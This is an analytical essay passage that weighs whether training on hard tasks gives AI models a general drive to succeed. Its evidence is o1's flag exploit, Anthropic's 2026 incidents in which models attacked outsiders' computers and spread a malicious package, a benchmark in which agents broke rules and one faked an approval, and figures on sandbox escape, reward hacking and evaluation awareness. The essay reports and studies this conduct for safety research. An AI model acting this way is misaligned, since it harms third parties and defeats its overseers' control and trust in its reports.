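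The drive to succeed that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is a pattern of behaviour. They write that a machine need not feel determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue had no passion for chess. An agent can also pursue its assigned task doggedly without having goals of its own. They discuss separately how a system acquires the wrong goals, so evidence of tenacity supports only part of their case.

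### The broken security exercise

Yudkowsky and Soares take their main example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one exercise, the target system was not running because of a fault in the test, but o1 found a weakness in the surrounding software and used it to get the flag. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

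A general drive to succeed would explain this behavior, but so would skill. Restarting a server that is down is routine work for an engineer and doesn't take unusual tenacity. The task may also have been badly specified. The model was assigned to break into things, and if it was scored only on finding the flag, it had no reason to prefer the intended route.

All three explanations could be partly right, and a single episode can't separate them. Researchers would need to know how often o1 does this across many broken tasks, including some unrelated to computers and some that offer an easy way out. They would also need to run the same tests on a copy of the model from before its reinforcement learning.

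### Whether the model itself has to persist

The first premise may be too strong. The essay *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"* defines relentlessness as the ability to keep trying after failing. It argues that language models do difficult intellectual work with little of this ability, because they know a great deal and are good at spotting useful connections. It also attributes to Yudkowsky the reply that a system without relentlessness eventually gets stuck, and someone then builds one that doesn't get stuck.

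More recent models seem more persistent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model took some 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag, and then looked elsewhere.

Another objection is that the software around a model can supply the persistence, by prompting it to continue or restarting it whenever it stops. *Unfinished-Bench* (November 2026) measures the effect of this pressure. It has 97 office tasks in seven fictional organisations, such as releasing a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule, and nobody is available to approve an exception, so it can comply only by leaving the task unfinished. The rule appears in an internal document in one version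 and in the user's request in another.

The researchers ran 12 open models on these tasks with and without persistence. In the persistence condition, they kept the software's standing instructions to complete the work, added a sentence telling the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times.

| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
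|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents rarely broke rules out of ignorance. In 98.3% of the violations that involved persistence and broke a documented rule, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. One agent recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given, then filed the document that required it.

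Telling agents to continue seems to have mattered more than restarting them. Half of the additional violations came before the software first restarted the agent, so the opening instructions alone had an effect. When the software restarted agents with only a notice that the message was automatic, violations differed significantly from the condition without persistence in just one of 24 comparisons.

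This experiment varied persistence through instructions and software, without further training. It therefore can't show whether training on hard tasks creates a general drive to succeed, and it did not include models trained to persist through long runs. It does show that persistence would not become harmless if it came from the software instead of the model. The models also responded very differently to the same instructions. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke documented rules in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so the effect depends heavily on what a model is like before it is told to keep going.

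### What training for success rewards

The second premise holds only if persistence earns more reward than stopping. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each attempt subtracts 0.1, perhaps because the developer rewards speed. An agent with a 30% chance of succeeding on its next attempt should continue. If repeated failures have lowered that chance to 5%, it should stop. Training with such a penalty teaches an agent when to give up, and too large a penalty teaches it to give up too early. Even a model trained with ordinary rewards for correct answers can stop too soon, as in the visual searches described earlier.

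A defender of the argument can reply that the penalty for another attempt is often tiny compared with the value of solving a hard problem. If there is no penalty, stopping earns the same reward as failing, so any further attempt does at least as well on average as giving up, however unlikely it is to succeed and however unwelcome its method.

Developers can change this by rewarding an agent for stopping. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and can't tell whether the task is still possible. In a share *q* of such cases it is impossible, and the agent earns 1 for reporting this. In the rest, another attempt succeeds with probability *s* and earns 1. Reporting earns *q* on average and trying again earns (1 − *q*)*s*, so reporting is better when

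q > s / (1 + s)

If *s* is 0.6, the threshold is 37.5%. If training includes no impossible tasks, reporting is never the better choice. If it includes too many, the agent learns to give up on tasks it could have finished.

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it trained Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents. It had altered some training tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that these tasks made models lazier. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of conduct, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out these tasks a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness.

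A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of tasks about respecting boundaries. Another model then scored how much each version reasoned its way around constraints, from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the copy with the extra tasks 2.8, and the released model 4.1. So the rest of the ordinary training didn't make this fault worse, and the extra tasks reduced it further. However, the score measures biased reasoning rather than persistence.

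### One general tendency or many local ones

A network might learn to persist separately in each kind of task. The key-and-chest study suggests one mechanism can handle many rules, but those rules were nearly identical in form. Reinforcement learning in one text environment barely improved average scores in others.

Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution also supports both answers. People who actively pursued food, better tools and allies left more descendants than people who lazed around, so selection favoured tenacity. But selection for success can evidently produce many local drives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution gave humans separate desires for such things, when a single drive to have descendants could in principle have covered them all.

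If a network does learn something general, it may include when to stop, because the rule that earns the most reward is usually to continue only while continuing is worthwhile. But training defines "worthwhile" by reward, so this weakens the argument less than it might seem to. An agent could learn to judge very well when more effort is futile without learning to recognise when people don't want it to continue.

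The book illustrates the problem with a fictional AI called Sable, whose developers have trained it on every long task they could devise and separately trained it not to escape. While working on hard mathematics, Sable develops new ways of thinking, and some of the prohibitions it learned no longer apply to them. The essay on resourcefulness takes this to mean that training to keep trying generalises further than training to respect safeguards. The story isn't evidence for that claim, but the claim can be tested. Nobody seems to have compared how far persistence and restraint transfer after equal amounts of training in each.

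### The 2026 incidents

The four incidents seem to fit the fourth premise well. In each exercise, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In three of the four, the model attacked outsiders' computers after failing to find the flag by the intended route or losing access to its target. Anthropic attributes this partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

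Drive, skill and a faulty test could all have contributed, as with o1. But Anthropic could study the causes by editing the records and letting the models continue from different points.

Mythos 5 was the most persistent. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's database. It mostly described the internet as a simulation. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, although in 22% of continuations it then searched for a simulated way to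 do so.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it came just before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A drive to finish could have returned during those turns, or the model may simply have continued the pattern in its recent context, as the shopping and household agents did after their task changed.

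The other models were easier to stop. An unreleased research model had lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the model resumed from a point soon after the shutdown, it gave up within four turns every time. When it resumed from a later point, after it had begun to consider whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

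An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made the target of its exercise unreachable, then tried to abort the exercise. The abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine. At least part of its persistence in this case came from software that prevented it from stopping.

Permission had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7's behavior. The model had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and it engaged with the company's site in about 69% of continuations. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and a firm message in the user's turn reduced it to zero. A model with an unconditional drive to succeed would not have stopped so easily when given a message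 or an exit.

Anthropic found these cases in searches that eventually covered 481 million transcripts, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate applies only to one exercise.

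Anthropic also tested eight models in simulations. One simulation was a flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. The others were coding and data tasks that the model could complete only by probing or leaving its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
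| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's result on one test does little to predict its result on the other, as with OpenAI's evaluations of good conduct. The correlation between the columns is only about 0.2, and it is negative when Mythos 5 is excluded. Eight related models are too few to settle whether there is one general drive, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order. But the figures seem to fit separate tendencies better.

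Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, explains most of the differences between models in the sandbox test. In another simulation, none of the eight models attacked an outside company, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training can cause boundary-breaking in new situations, but that training rewarded cheating rather than success on hard tasks with sound scoring. Hard tasks may still increase reward hacking, because a model that can't find an honest solution gains more from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

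### What a fall between versions can show

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether models will reach outside a sandbox. Anthropic gives the models routine tasks and leaves something useful outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

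The size of the fall depends on what counts as misbehaviour. A Chinese news report on Siren, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), separates reaching outside the sandbox from using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Such use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models seem to have become much better at leaving alone what they find, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Telling models about the sandbox and asking them to stop and report problems cut these attempts by 68% to 96%.

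The fall shows that a more capable model need not be more reckless, which counts against the simplest reading of "comes automatically". But training on hard tasks could still create a drive to succeed. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, though its researchers think examples and training tasks about boundaries may have helped. If so, hard tasks may still push models to persist while other training holds them back.

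Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such a fall. In their story, earlier versions of Sable also learned to avoid the fake escape routes its developers had set up. Their argument implies trouble in situations that the corrective training did not cover. Mythos 5.1's behavior gives some reason to take this seriously. It never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's September simulation, but it misused outside resources in about one in eight Siren scenarios.

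Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that such suspicion appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic gives little indication of how it changes the model's behaviour. The suspicion could make the newer model look safer than it is. It could also make the model look less safe, since in the September flag exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they regarded the situation as at least partly fake.

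Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell how much of the change in their scores comes from training on hard tasks. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on hard tasks and one on easy tasks, with equally reliable scoring and all other training kept the same. They would then compare how the copies respond to obstacles, prohibitions and offers to stop in unfamiliar settings.
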